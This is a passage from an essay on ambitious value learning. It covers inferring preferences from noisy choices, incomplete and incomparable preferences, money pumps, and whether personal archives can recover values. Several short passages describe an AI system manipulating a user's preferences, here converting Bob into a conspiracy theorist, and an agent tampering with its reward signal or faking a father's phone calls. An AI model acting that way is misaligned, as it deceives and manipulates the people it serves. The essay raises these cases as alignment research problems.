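Ambitious value learning requires more than accurate prediction, though. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that represents her as valuing smoking could predict her smoking almost perfectly. A shop could use that model to decide how many packets to stock, but a machine that used it to act for her would keep her supplied with cigarettes. The "as if" defence justifies using a fitted function to forecast choices, but using it to choose on someone's behalf requires a further argument that the function represents what she wants.

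### A learner that stays uncertain

A cautious designer can keep many candidate functions rather than commit to the one that fits best. A Bayesian learner starts by giving each candidate a probability, then revises the probabilities after every choice it observes. It can ask a question when the candidates would lead to different actions.

An assistant might start by treating three possibilities as equally likely: the woman prefers A by 1.10, she prefers B by 1.10, or she is indifferent. She would then answer A with probability 0.75, 0.25 or 0.5 respectively. After she says A once, the probabilities of the three possibilities become one half, one sixth and one third. A second A raises the probability that she prefers A to 64 per cent. At that stage, the assistant has good reason to ask her more before turning down job B.

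*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats value learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameters that determine it. She therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behaviour separately. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to solve such games, which also works without assuming that the person is rational. In its solutions, the person chose especially informative actions and the robot interpreted them as lessons.

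*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) proposes that robots also seek evidence by acting in ways that prompt revealing reactions from people. It counts corrections, comparisons and orders as evidence alongside ordinary behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder method, training several reward models and asking contractors about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this made performance worse.

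This answers much of the criticism that a fitted function is overconfident. It makes a machine less likely to act on a few ambiguous choices, and it gives the woman a chance to correct it. But the assistant is uncertain only about which function she has. Suppose it keeps asking and she eventually gives 50 answers for A and 50 for B. Those answers are (4/3)^50, or nearly 1.8 million, times as probable if she is indifferent as they are if she prefers either option by 1.10. The assistant now puts the chance that she is not indifferent at about one in a million. If she was undecided, more questions have made it more confident in a wrong answer, because "has not decided" was never among the candidates. The cooperative game has the same problem, because its rules assume that the person already knows her own reward function.

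### Modelling the mistakes

In the most ambitious version of the defence, analysts try to shrink the noise term by explaining the errors in it. People deviate from their interests in systematic ways, and an analyst who knows those ways can use them to infer the interests from the choices. Evans and colleagues built a model that does this for two common problems, false beliefs and inconsistency over time.

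They represented the inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by a number that grows with the delay. If the divisor is one plus the delay in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the $100. A month earlier, $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, but she takes the $100 when the day comes.

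In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person goes out to eat three times and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for random error infers that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model also allows for the possibility that she sets out for the café and gives in to temptation when her route passes the doughnut shop. It assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. The same model can infer false beliefs. For example, someone who walks to a closed noodle shop may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

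People seem to reason like this about one another. Evans and colleagues showed similar routes to 120 participants, who gave their highest ratings to the explanations that the person had given in to temptation or had taken a detour to avoid it. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* reviews evidence that even preschool children infer what someone likes from whether her choices differ from a random sample, and that a Bayesian model of choice accounts for such findings.

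*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) models a person who is unsure what she perceives and knows that her movements are imprecise. It uses a neural network to approximate her best response, which makes it practical to infer her prior beliefs and how much she wants to avoid different errors. Variation that a simple fit would treat as noise then provides evidence about her perception or motor control.

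Chan and colleagues found that irrationality can make a person's reward easier to infer. They simulated eight kinds of irrational person in small decision problems. For seven of them, some degree of irrationality made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, provided the learner knew which kind of irrationality the person had. In one of their examples, a driver is behind a slower car. A rational driver merges in the same way whether or not she cares much about speed, so an observer can't infer her preference from her driving. A short-sighted driver who likes speed tries to pass at once, which reveals her preference.

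The gain depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, the result was sometimes worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the initial guess. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than assuming noise. This supports modelling biases rather than relying on the plain Boltzmann rule, which treats them as noise.

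Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulations because the researcher writes the reward function and can check the answer against it. With a real person there is nothing to check against, so a researcher with mistaken assumptions about the person's biases could stay mistaken indefinitely. Calling a choice biased also assumes a preference that the choice departs from. A richer model might explain the woman's unsent acceptance of job B as a moment of temptation, but only if she preferred A.

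### One function behind all the data

These methods vary widely in sophistication, but they usually assume that a single, stable utility function underlies everything the person did. *Constructive Alignment* identifies a single objective with unchanging authority as the common premise of inverse reinforcement learning, preference learning and training on human feedback.

The premise determines which parts of a record an analyst can safely discard. Suppose the woman answered B the first 25 times, had a long talk with her father, and answered A the next 75 times. The fit again gives 1.10, as it would if the 25 B answers had been scattered at random. Ignoring the order would lose nothing if one fixed function and independent errors produced the answers, because the count would be a sufficient statistic. But if she changed her mind, the order is the most important thing in the record, and 1.10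 does not describe her preference either before or after the talk.

An analyst can let the function change over time, and would then find the break after the 25th answer. This describes the choices better, but the analyst must still decide which function a machine should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will accept the initial loss and convert him, provided it looks more than two steps ahead. A system that always uses his initial ratings will not convert him, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one.

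Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the right objective when preferences change. Each either rewarded undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. Adding Bob's state of mind to the model does not help, because being able to predict both sets of ratings does not settle which should count.

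## The view that an undecided person's choices are not noise

Bob, the man whose AI system could turn him into a conspiracy theorist, had a definite rating before he changed and another afterwards, but the woman with two job offers may have had no ranking of them. She may have accepted A on Friday only because both offers were about to expire. If so, her choice did not reflect any utility function, even one that changes over time. Some critics of value learning think people often choose this way, and that analysts are wrong to describe the resulting inconsistency as noise.

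### The argument in steps

1. People sometimes have to choose before they have formed a preference between the options.
2. The usual noise models treat every choice as the product of a definite difference in utility and a random error.
3. An analyst who fits such a model to a choice of this kind will therefore attribute to the person a difference in utility that she did not have. A difference of zero is no exception, because it represents indifference, and she was not indifferent.
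4. The fitted function cannot represent an open question, so anyone who keeps the function and discards the choices loses the fact that the question was open.
5. A machine that maximises the function will therefore settle such questions for her, on the strength of preferences she never had.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to this when they warn that a system with a complete ranking might reliably promote some outcomes over others even though people have "yet to form a preference" between them. They have in mind an AI system that pushes people into particular careers because it was programmed to rank those careers as best.

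The claims about the model are hard to dispute, since a function that gives each job a number must either rank two jobs or tie them. It is less clear that people choose without a preference. A defender of value learning could also accept that they do and ask what harm there is in settling a question that nobody else has settled. The argument also allows that many choices do contain noise. For example, someone who ticks the wrong box has made an error, which belongs in the noise term.

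### Choosing without a preference

Economists have long known that completeness is a strong assumption. Robert Aumann thought it perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. In 1962 he showed that without it, under fairly mild conditions, one can still assign numbers so that whenever a person prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher number. But a higher number no longer implies that she prefers the option, so someone who has only the numbers cannot tell which rankings reflect her preferences and which come only from the way the numbers were assigned.

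A person can lack a preference in more than one way. In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when a difference in their preferences determines what they take, and pick when they are indifferent and no reason favours either option. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who may take one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. According to *The Concept of Picking*, a person whose reasons single out no option has to rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. The guest takes the nearest sweet, so her selection reflects its position and not her values. Value learning handles this case well, because it is correct to assign the sweets equal utility.

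Treating an undecided person's choices as noise works less well when there are strong reasons on both sides and the person can't weigh them against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She isn't indifferent, and would probably be offended if someone suggested tossing a coin. The philosopher Isaac Levi understood such cases as unresolved conflicts. Chang (2002) reports in *The Possibility of Parity* that, on Levi's view, each of the usual rankings remains admissible for her, including "A is better" and "B is better". This could describe a person who favours one option on Monday and the other on Wednesday.

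She can still act reasonably. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimising, or taking an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which in his usage means taking one that is not worse than any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that a person with two unranked options can always maximise in this sense. So her signature may be rational and still give no evidence that she ranked A above B.

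### The small-improvement argument

Indifference and incomparability can look the same in a single choice, but a small bonus distinguishes them. Suppose the woman prefers neither job, and the firm offering A then adds $1,000 to the salary. She prefers this improved offer, A+, to A, since it is the same job with more money. If she had been indifferent between A and B, she would now prefer A+ to B. Many people in her position would instead be as undecided between A+ and B as they were before.

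No utility function fits this pattern. If U represented her preferences, then

- U(A+) > U(A), because she prefers A+ to A;
- U(A) = U(B), because she prefers neither;
- U(A+) = U(B), because she prefers neither of these either.

The two equalities together give U(A+) = U(A), which contradicts the first line.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Leonard Savage hinted at the argument in 1954, Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. These early versions concerned preferences. Later philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Chang, applied the argument to the question of which option is *better*, with examples such as a career in law and a career in philosophy. A value learner needs the version about preferences. That version is easier to defend, because the woman might lack a preference even if one job would be better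 for her.

A utility function could still describe her if she notices only differences in value above some threshold. Suppose A has the value 0, B has 0.6 and A+ has 1.2, and she has no preference between options whose values lie within 1 of each other. She will then prefer A+ to A and rank neither against B. But if she would always take an extra $1,000 for the same job, her threshold must be worth less than $1,000, and she can be undecided between A and B only over a salary range of less than $2,000. This model therefore can't describe someone who stays undecided when A's salary is raised or lowered by $5,000.

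A more popular objection is that she does rank the jobs but doesn't know how she ranks them. Chang thinks this is implausible in at least some cases. You might taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would taste better than the first cup, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be missing about your own tastes. Chang also describes a committee that compares two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither shows more talent. She argues that the members have positive evidence for their verdict, and that anyone who insists they are wrong must explain why careful people keep making the same mistake. The woman's present preference between the two jobs seems more like the tea case than the committee case, although she could be wrong about how much she would enjoy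 either job.

Chang also has a version that doesn't depend on any particular example. She starts with a legal career so well paid that it is clearly better than a given career in philosophy, and lowers the salary a dollar at a time until the legal career is clearly worse. If the legal career were always better, worse or exactly as good, at some point a single dollar would change it from better to worse. She finds it incredible that a dollar could make that difference between two such different careers. Her critics reply that the same reasoning would prove that nobody is bald, since a single hair never makes the difference. They conclude that "better" is vague, so that for some salaries it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better.

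Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo are so different that neither seems more creative than the other, nor do they seem equally creative. Yet Mozart is plainly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors between Michelangelo and the bad one, each slightly less creative than the last. If such a small difference cannot make two artists incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Chang points out that if some things are on a par, standard utility functions may be unable to model rational preferences.

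This dispute matters little for value learning. A function that ranks A+ above B is wrong in much the same way whether the woman finds them incomparable, she regards them as on a par, or it is indeterminate whether she prefers A+ to B. The function could be right only if she has a hidden ranking.

### Three people who choose A half the time

Suppose Ines, Nadia and Carol each have two job offers, A and B. Over several weeks, a researcher asks each of them 100 times which job she would take, and each answers A 50 times.

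Ines is indifferent. She has weighed everything up and finds the two jobs exactly equal. Nadia finds the jobs incomparable, and her answer depends on whether she has just been thinking about money or about her parents. Carol is making up her mind. She answers A 10 of the first 50 times she is asked and 40 of the last 50.

The pooled fit ignores the order of the answers. For each woman it gives a scaled utility difference of 0, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.39 to 0.39. As with the assistant that kept asking questions, more answers in the same proportions would make the analyst more confident that all three women are indifferent, although only Ines is.

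*A short dialogue on comparability of values* mocks the inference that someone who can't choose between a candlelit dinner and a walk on the beach probably values them about equally. One speaker makes this inference, and the other asks whether a mile is heavier than an hour. Nobody can answer that either, but it doesn't follow that a mile and an hour weigh the same. The analogy shows that failing to choose is weak evidence of a tie. It doesn't show that comparing a person's options is equally meaningless, and one reader objected that people's preferences do show in their actions, though very noisily.

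Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that, if choosing means maximising some value, a choice can be difficult only because it is hard to calculate. The fitted difference is 0 both for a guest choosing from a bowl of sweets and for Nadia, who has been losing sleep over her choice.

#### When job A gains a bonus

Now the firm offering A adds $1,000, making the offer A+, and a machine chooses for each woman by maximising her fitted utility function. A and B had equal utility, so A+ has slightly more than B. The machine always takes the option with higher utility, however small the gap, so it accepts A+ for all three women.

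For Ines this is right. She gains $1,000 and gives up nothing she minds losing.

Whether the machine can defensibly choose A+ for Nadia depends on what it is there to do. If it had to sign something on her behalf before a deadline, A+ would be defensible, since it isn't worse than B by her own standards. But the function also gives the machine grounds to turn down B without asking her, spend part of the bonus on securing A+, or steer her towards A+ in conversation. If the other firm then offered $1,001, the machine would switch to B with the same certainty. And if it served a thousand people like Nadia, who would otherwise have divided about evenly between the two employers, it would send all of them to whichever employer had made the last small concession.

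Carol gets a suitable result by luck, because the bonus went to A, which she has come to prefer. If the $1,000 had gone to B, the machine would have accepted B for her, even though she was by then choosing A four times out of five. A fit that takes the order of her answers into account would avoid this. It gives a difference of −1.39 for the first half of her answers and +1.39 for the second, and makes the sequence about 235 million times as probable as the pooled fit does.

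Even so, the better fit does not show whether Carol will stop at 80 per cent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) analyses what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the learner has "no regret", meaning roughly that her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero, he can work out her preferred action in each situation, but in general nothing more about her preferences. He can infer more if she follows the Boltzmann rule. Both results assume that there is a true reward for her to learn. This assumption fits Carol if she is discovering which job suits her, but not if she is forming the preference as she goes.

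#### Telling Nadia from Ines

The order of their choices doesn't separate Nadia from Ines, since neither woman's preferences are changing, but the bonus does. Suppose the researcher asks each of them to choose between A+ and A 100 times, and between A+ and B 100 times. Both take A+ over A 99 times, which corresponds to a utility difference of ln 99, or about 4.60. Because utility differences add and the model gives A and B equal utility, it predicts that each woman will also take A+ over B 99 times. Ines does, but Nadia takes A+ over B only 50 times.

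An analyst who fits a single utility function to Nadia's 300 answers gets a compromise. The utilities that make those answers most probable put B about 0.74 above A, and A+ about 0.74 above B.

| Comparison | Nadia's answers | Prediction of the best-fitting function |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 99% | 81% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 68% |
| B over A | 50% | 68% |

The function contains two preferences that Nadia does not have, and it understates the only one she does have.

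Economists can improve the fit by letting the errors for A and A+ rise and fall together. This is reasonable, because most of what makes Nadia waver about A applies equally to A+. Such a model can predict all three of her percentages. But the average utility of A+ in the model is still slightly higher than that of B, so a machine that maximises average utility would still accept A+ for her. The change therefore fixes noise models' poor predictions about undecided people, but does not resolve the objection to acting on those models.

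### A broader case against learning preferences

Incompleteness is one part of a longer critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty, so preferences are not basic facts about people, and that a bare ranking leaves those reasons and values out. They propose to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, trades the values off against each other where she can, and then acts on the resulting ranking, whether or not it is complete.

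Nadia's evaluations of the two jobs are clear. Job A pays more, and job B is closer to her parents. The comparison in the second stage fails because she has no rate at which she would exchange salary for closeness. In the third stage, she must still sign for one of the jobs by Friday. A method that infers utility directly from her signature skips the failed comparison.

They accept learned utility functions for systems with a narrow job, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People making these choices are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a learned reward can represent their preferences well enough. But they object to extending the method to an assistant that works across someone's whole life. They cite experiments indicating that incomplete preferences occur, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation. The approximation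 is widespread. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute.

They recommend an assistant that meets the standards people would apply to a good human assistant. When a person faced a hard choice, it would help her understand both options and stay agnostic about which she should take. For Nadia, it might find out whether firm A would let her work near her parents for part of the year.

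They also see a safety advantage in machines whose preferences are incomplete. A system that adds up reward across all its tasks has a reason to talk its user into giving it easier ones. A system with no preference between sequences of tasks would lack that reason, though they admit that nobody yet knows how to build such systems at scale.

The advice to stay agnostic works best when the person is there to make the decision. It gives less guidance to an ambitious value learner meant to keep pursuing someone's goals after her death, or to a machine that reads her archive and has nobody to ask. Either would have to do something about the questions she left open, even if that only meant preserving the options. The critique gives a reason not to regard the machine's decision as hers, but doesn't establish what the machine should decide.

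### Whether she had a preference all along

The best reply to the argument denies its first step. De Font-Reaulx holds that a person's values are how she would judge things if she encountered them. On this view, she can have a preference before she considers the question. He has never found a scorpion in his bedroom, but he values not having one there. He is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would agree, because a scorpion threatens things the cousin surely values, such as health. If Nadia's preference between the jobs is like this, it existed before she thought about it, and her wavering is only noise in her attempts to find it.

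This seems right about scorpions. Almost any way of thinking about it leads to the same conclusion, so a learner that inferred the preference from a person's other values would describe her correctly. De Font-Reaulx suggests that human attitudes to unprecedented catastrophes are just as easy to infer. If so, a machine could learn what matters most for its safety without waiting for anyone to deliberate, and the gaps in people's preferences would mostly concern other things.

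The job offers are different because Nadia has already encountered them, as far as anyone can before starting work, and she judged that she couldn't rank them. If a value is a disposition to judge, she may be disposed to remain undecided. De Font-Reaulx rules this out by representing each valuation as a single number, but the idea of a disposition doesn't require him to do so.

Her answer could also depend on how she deliberates, just as a year in either job might make her prefer that job. She might choose A if she starts with her bank statement and B if she starts with a weekend at her parents' house. Her dispositions would then be a list that pairs each way of deliberating with an answer. A utility function keeps only one entry from that list. She may say A half the time only because she happens to start with the bank statement half the time.

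An analyst might try to choose the right route by asking what the person would want if she knew more and thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works for changes that come from learning, but people's preferences also change through drift, an act of will or a transformative experience. In those cases, the later preferences are not necessarily better informed than the earlier ones.

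The largest decisions raise a further problem because they change the person judging. Ullmann-Margalit calls a decision "opting" when the person making it knows it is irrevocable and it is likely to change her beliefs and utilities. One of her examples is a gifted young person who must choose between becoming a concert pianist and becoming a physicist. The philosopher L. A. Paul later developed a similar idea in *Transformative Experience* (2014), where her best-known example is the decision to have a first child. If we ask how the young musician would judge a pianist's life on encountering it, we are asking someone that life has already shaped. The physicist she might have become could judge both lives differently, and the definition does not specify which of them to consult.

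Ullmann-Margalit adds that the rejected option keeps a "shadow presence" in such cases. The pianist still compares her life with the one she might have had in physics. A record of only her choice, or a utility function that ranked music above physics, would omit part of how she understands her life.

The dispositional reply therefore limits the argument but does not defeat it. Many apparent gaps in people's preferences are probably cases of not having looked. How many are real gaps is partly an empirical question, and repeated choices alone will not answer it.

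### Whether incomplete preferences invite exploitation

Another reply is that nobody should have incomplete preferences, because other people could exploit anyone who does. Suppose Nadia holds offer A+, and a recruiter proposes that she swap it for B. She ranks neither above the other, so she may agree. He then proposes swapping B for A, and she may agree again. She now has A, which is A+ without the $1,000. If he then sells A+ back to her for $500, she will pay, and he can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. It wouldn't work on Ines, who prefers A+ to B and would refuse the first swap.

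Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit the most extensive version of the argument to Johan Gustafsson, who defends completeness with a money pump and then uses completeness to derive the other axioms of expected utility theory. If he is right, a fully rational Nadia would have a utility function, and value learning would at least describe an improved version of her.

The standard answer is that she can keep her incomplete preferences and remember what she has given up. Under a rule discussed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, she never accepts an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She may still swap A+ for B, but when the recruiter offers A, she refuses because A is worse than the A+ she passed over. She keeps B, which she does not rank below A+, and the pump stops. Sami Petersen has formalised this approach in a rule for sequences of choices that makes people with incomplete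 preferences invulnerable to money pumps.

Much then depends on whether the past may matter to a rational person. Gustafsson assumes, roughly, that what Nadia should do now depends only on the options still open to her, so the A+ she gave up is irrelevant. This principle seems natural for gambling chips but much stranger for careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives several reasons why. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that a career succeeds only with some commitment, so constant switching defeats the reasons for taking up either one. John Broome holds that choosing law over music also means choosing law over any worse career in music, and that a person may later reverse this provided she disowns her earlier choice. Chang thinks that when other reasons run out, people can create new ones by committing themselves to an option.

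A subtler objection to rules of this kind is that someone who plans around every money pump may behave exactly like a person who picked a complete ranking at the start and stuck to it, so it is unclear what difference her incomplete preferences make. Defenders reply that she could just as well have made a different plan. This matters for value learning because an analyst who saw only her later choices would find them consistent with one utility function and would have no sign that she once lacked a complete ranking.

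*Randomization vs. Selection* shows that people who systematically randomise between options they cannot compare may lose money through a chain of such decisions, and that they can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one. People who randomise between options to which they are indifferent lose nothing. Tossing a coin is therefore risky for Nadia but harmless for Ines, which is another reason to treat them differently even though each says A half the time.

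Even a money pump that worked would show only that Nadia ought to complete her preferences, not that she has done so or that an analyst has found out what she thinks. It would also give her no reason to rank A above B, since either ranking would protect her.

Incompleteness raises a problem that no rule about past offers solves. The philosopher Caspar Hare asks how someone should choose between gambles whose outcomes she cannot rank. Suppose a coin decides Nadia's job. Under plan X, heads gives her A and tails gives her B, each with a $1,000 bonus. Under plan Y, heads gives her B and tails gives her A, with no bonus. However the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two plans give her. Yet X gives her the same chance of each job and $1,000 more. Hare thinks she should take X, and most people would. A utility function automatically ranks X above Y, but someone whose preferences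 remain incomplete needs a further principle to explain why she should take X.

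## Whether sensory and personal records contain enough to recover values

A utility function has to rank Nadia's two job offers or tie them, even though she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. An archive of raw records would not require a ranking. But a later interpreter could recover her values only if the records contained enough about them, which depends partly on what the archivist chose to record.

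### What a camera leaves out

Suppose Nadia and her brother sit side by side through a documentary about slaughterhouses, each wearing a camera. Afterwards he orders a steak and she gives up meat. Their recordings of the film are almost identical, so nobody could tell from them which sibling would give up meat. If people with the same sensory record can have different values, the record alone cannot determine those values, however long it is.

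In practice, few recordings are purely sensory. A camera on Nadia's coat moves with her, so it also shows that she walked past the steakhouse and stood outside office B for ten minutes before going in. We can learn something about her from these actions, but not much about her reasons. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Roman Sitelew argue that round-the-clock recording misses most of the important events in a life, because those events happened long ago, in private, or in the person's thoughts.

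*To Memories and Beyond* (2026) points out that earlier work on first-person video relied on task labels or labels from outsiders. An outsider can label a clip "woman reads contract", but only the woman can add that the second page frightened her. The project therefore pairs several years of people's photos and videos with their own annotations.

The obvious reply is to store a person's responses as well as her sensory inputs, or to preserve the mind that produced the responses. Most defenders of archives already accept this. Turchin recommends active self-description, and Christiano's construction starts from a person's recorded outputs as well as her inputs. Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that sensory data are enough, but few people who plan to be reconstructed were relying on that claim.

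Another problem is that people adapt their responses to their audience. *Value Faces* (2026) presents a system that uses language models to infer values from a person's messages and show her how her self-presentation has varied between relationships and over time. Nadia might come across as ambitious in messages to her manager, and as willing to give up any job for her family in messages to her mother. Both could be sincere. Averaging the messages would produce a description of her that neither her manager nor her mother would recognise. Storing who she was writing to would help, but it would not settle which set of messages better reflects her values.

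### Situations that never came up

Even a complete record of someone's responses covers only the situations she was in. Suppose Nadia's choices depended on just 50 yes-or-no features of her circumstances, such as whether her father was well and whether she had slept. These features can combine in 2^50 ways, or about 1.1 quadrillion. If she met a new combination every second for eighty years, she would meet about 2.5 billion of them, or only about two in every million.

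An observer doesn't need to see every combination if a person's choices follow from something simpler, as in de Font-Reaulx's example of the scorpion in the bedroom. Such inference works well for situations that resemble recorded ones or that threaten something the person obviously cares about. It is less reliable for questions an ambitious value learner might have to answer, such as whether people should be able to edit their own memories.

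Shah's simulated worlds, in which researchers may test a person with false memories, would fill gaps in the records by experiment. *What is ambitious value learning?* explains that this lets him set aside distributional shift, the risk that a learned function will fail in circumstances unlike those that produced the data. That risk does not arise if the data can include every situation.

Wei Dai objected that such experiments change the person. Suppose researchers want to know how Nadia would choose as an elderly widow on Mars. They would have to give her decades of memories of a marriage and an emigration, and the woman who then made the choice might have quite different values from Nadia's. Shah suggested keeping her real memories and adding to them, which makes the starting point less arbitrary. But she would still need new experiences to become that widow, and different experiences could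 leave her with different values.

Dai then suggested learning the function in two stages. The machine would first learn only what conditions a person wants to live in while she works out her values. She might want somewhere safe to think, other people to talk to, and an AI that helps without pushing her. The machine would then learn her utility function only from simulated lives that met those conditions. This seems promising for someone like Nadia, who can't say which job she wants but may be quite sure that she wants to decide after a good night's sleep and without a recruiter in the room.

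Shah replied that the plan depends on the assumption that anything people do may be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most assumptions about human error, but that it could still be wrong. For example, people might ask for protection from manipulation when they would have been better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go, and said he wanted that protection only because he did not know how to let an AI make such arguments safely.

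Another commenter was less worried. He accepted that he might have different values if he had read the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer. But he hoped that, without outside pressure, the order in which he met new arguments would rarely make him stop caring about something he now considers very important. If he is right, a record of a person today could be a good guide to her most important values, even if it left many smaller questions open. The exchange gives no evidence on whether most people are like this, and the commenter suspected that he identified with his considered goals more than most people do.

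### Values about the world

Even if an archive contained Nadia's response to every possible experience, many of the things she values would not be experiences. She wants her father to be well, which is different from wanting phone calls in which he sounds well. The archive can still be evidence of what she wants for him, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. The difficulty is deciding whether to describe her values in terms of her sensations or of things in the world.

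Describing values in terms of things in the world is risky because people's ideas about what the world contains can change. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment. A utility function assigns numbers to the states in that model. If the agent adopts a better model, the function may no longer apply to anything in it, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental in its model and may not appear there at all, so it can no longer tell how good any state is.

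People go through something similar. A man might keep a promise to his late grandmother because he thinks she is watching, then stop believing in an afterlife. He wanted to please her, but he no longer believes there is anyone to please, so he has to work out whether he also cared about her memory or about keeping his word.

A utility function defined over sensory data avoids the crisis, because the possible sequences of signals from an agent's sensors stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about atoms or ghosts. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent, takes this approach by maximising the numbers that arrive through a reward channel. The approach might also appeal to an archivist, because no discovery in physics could make a list of the inputs a person liked and disliked obsolete.

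The agent then no longer has any reason to care about the world beyond its sensors. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers want an agent to change its environment. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it. A machine that maximised a function over Nadia's sensory inputs could do equally well by looking after her father or by faking his phone calls. If the fakes were perfect, she would hear the same sounds either way, and the function would have to give both cases the same number, however much of what she hears was recorded.

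De Blanc's own proposal is to translate the old utility function into the new model. Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. For each state s in O₁, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state t in O₀. The utility of the new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U₀(t), summing over the old states t.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a second map in the opposite direction and chooses the pair that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates its situation into the other model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensory data.

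De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. His program matched the old ends to the new ends, and split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third positions. The translated utility function gives 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

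The result is less intuitive if the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second position from the left. The same map then gives 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the new middle. The agent had no attitude to the middle position before, because its old model didn't contain one, so the 0.5 comes from the method of translation. A program that translated Nadia's values in this way could produce a definite number for a question she had never considered, which is what critics of value learning object to.

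De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it would take too much computation for large ones. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. That is an argument for preserving the person as well as a list of their values. The man who stopped believing in an afterlife could work out what his promise now meant to him, but a list of his values would not contain the answer. Preserving the person this way is possible only if records can capture how that particular person thinks.

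### Predicting a thousand people's answers

Researchers have begun to test this with digital twins, which are language models given one person's records and instructed to answer as that person would. They hold back some of the person's answers and see how well the twin predicts them. A good result shows that the model can predict the person from the record, but a bad result is harder to interpret because a better model might have got more out of the same record.

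Park, Zou and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,052 US adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants also took a personality test and the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. They played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated these measures. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different parts of each person's record and asked it to predict survey answers they had withheld.

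| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Divided by participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

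The last column gives normalized accuracy, which is each score divided by 79.5 per cent, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. Earlier figures from the same project, which Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) cite in *Synthetic Personalities*, were 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 for interviews and surveys together, and 0.74 for demographics alone.

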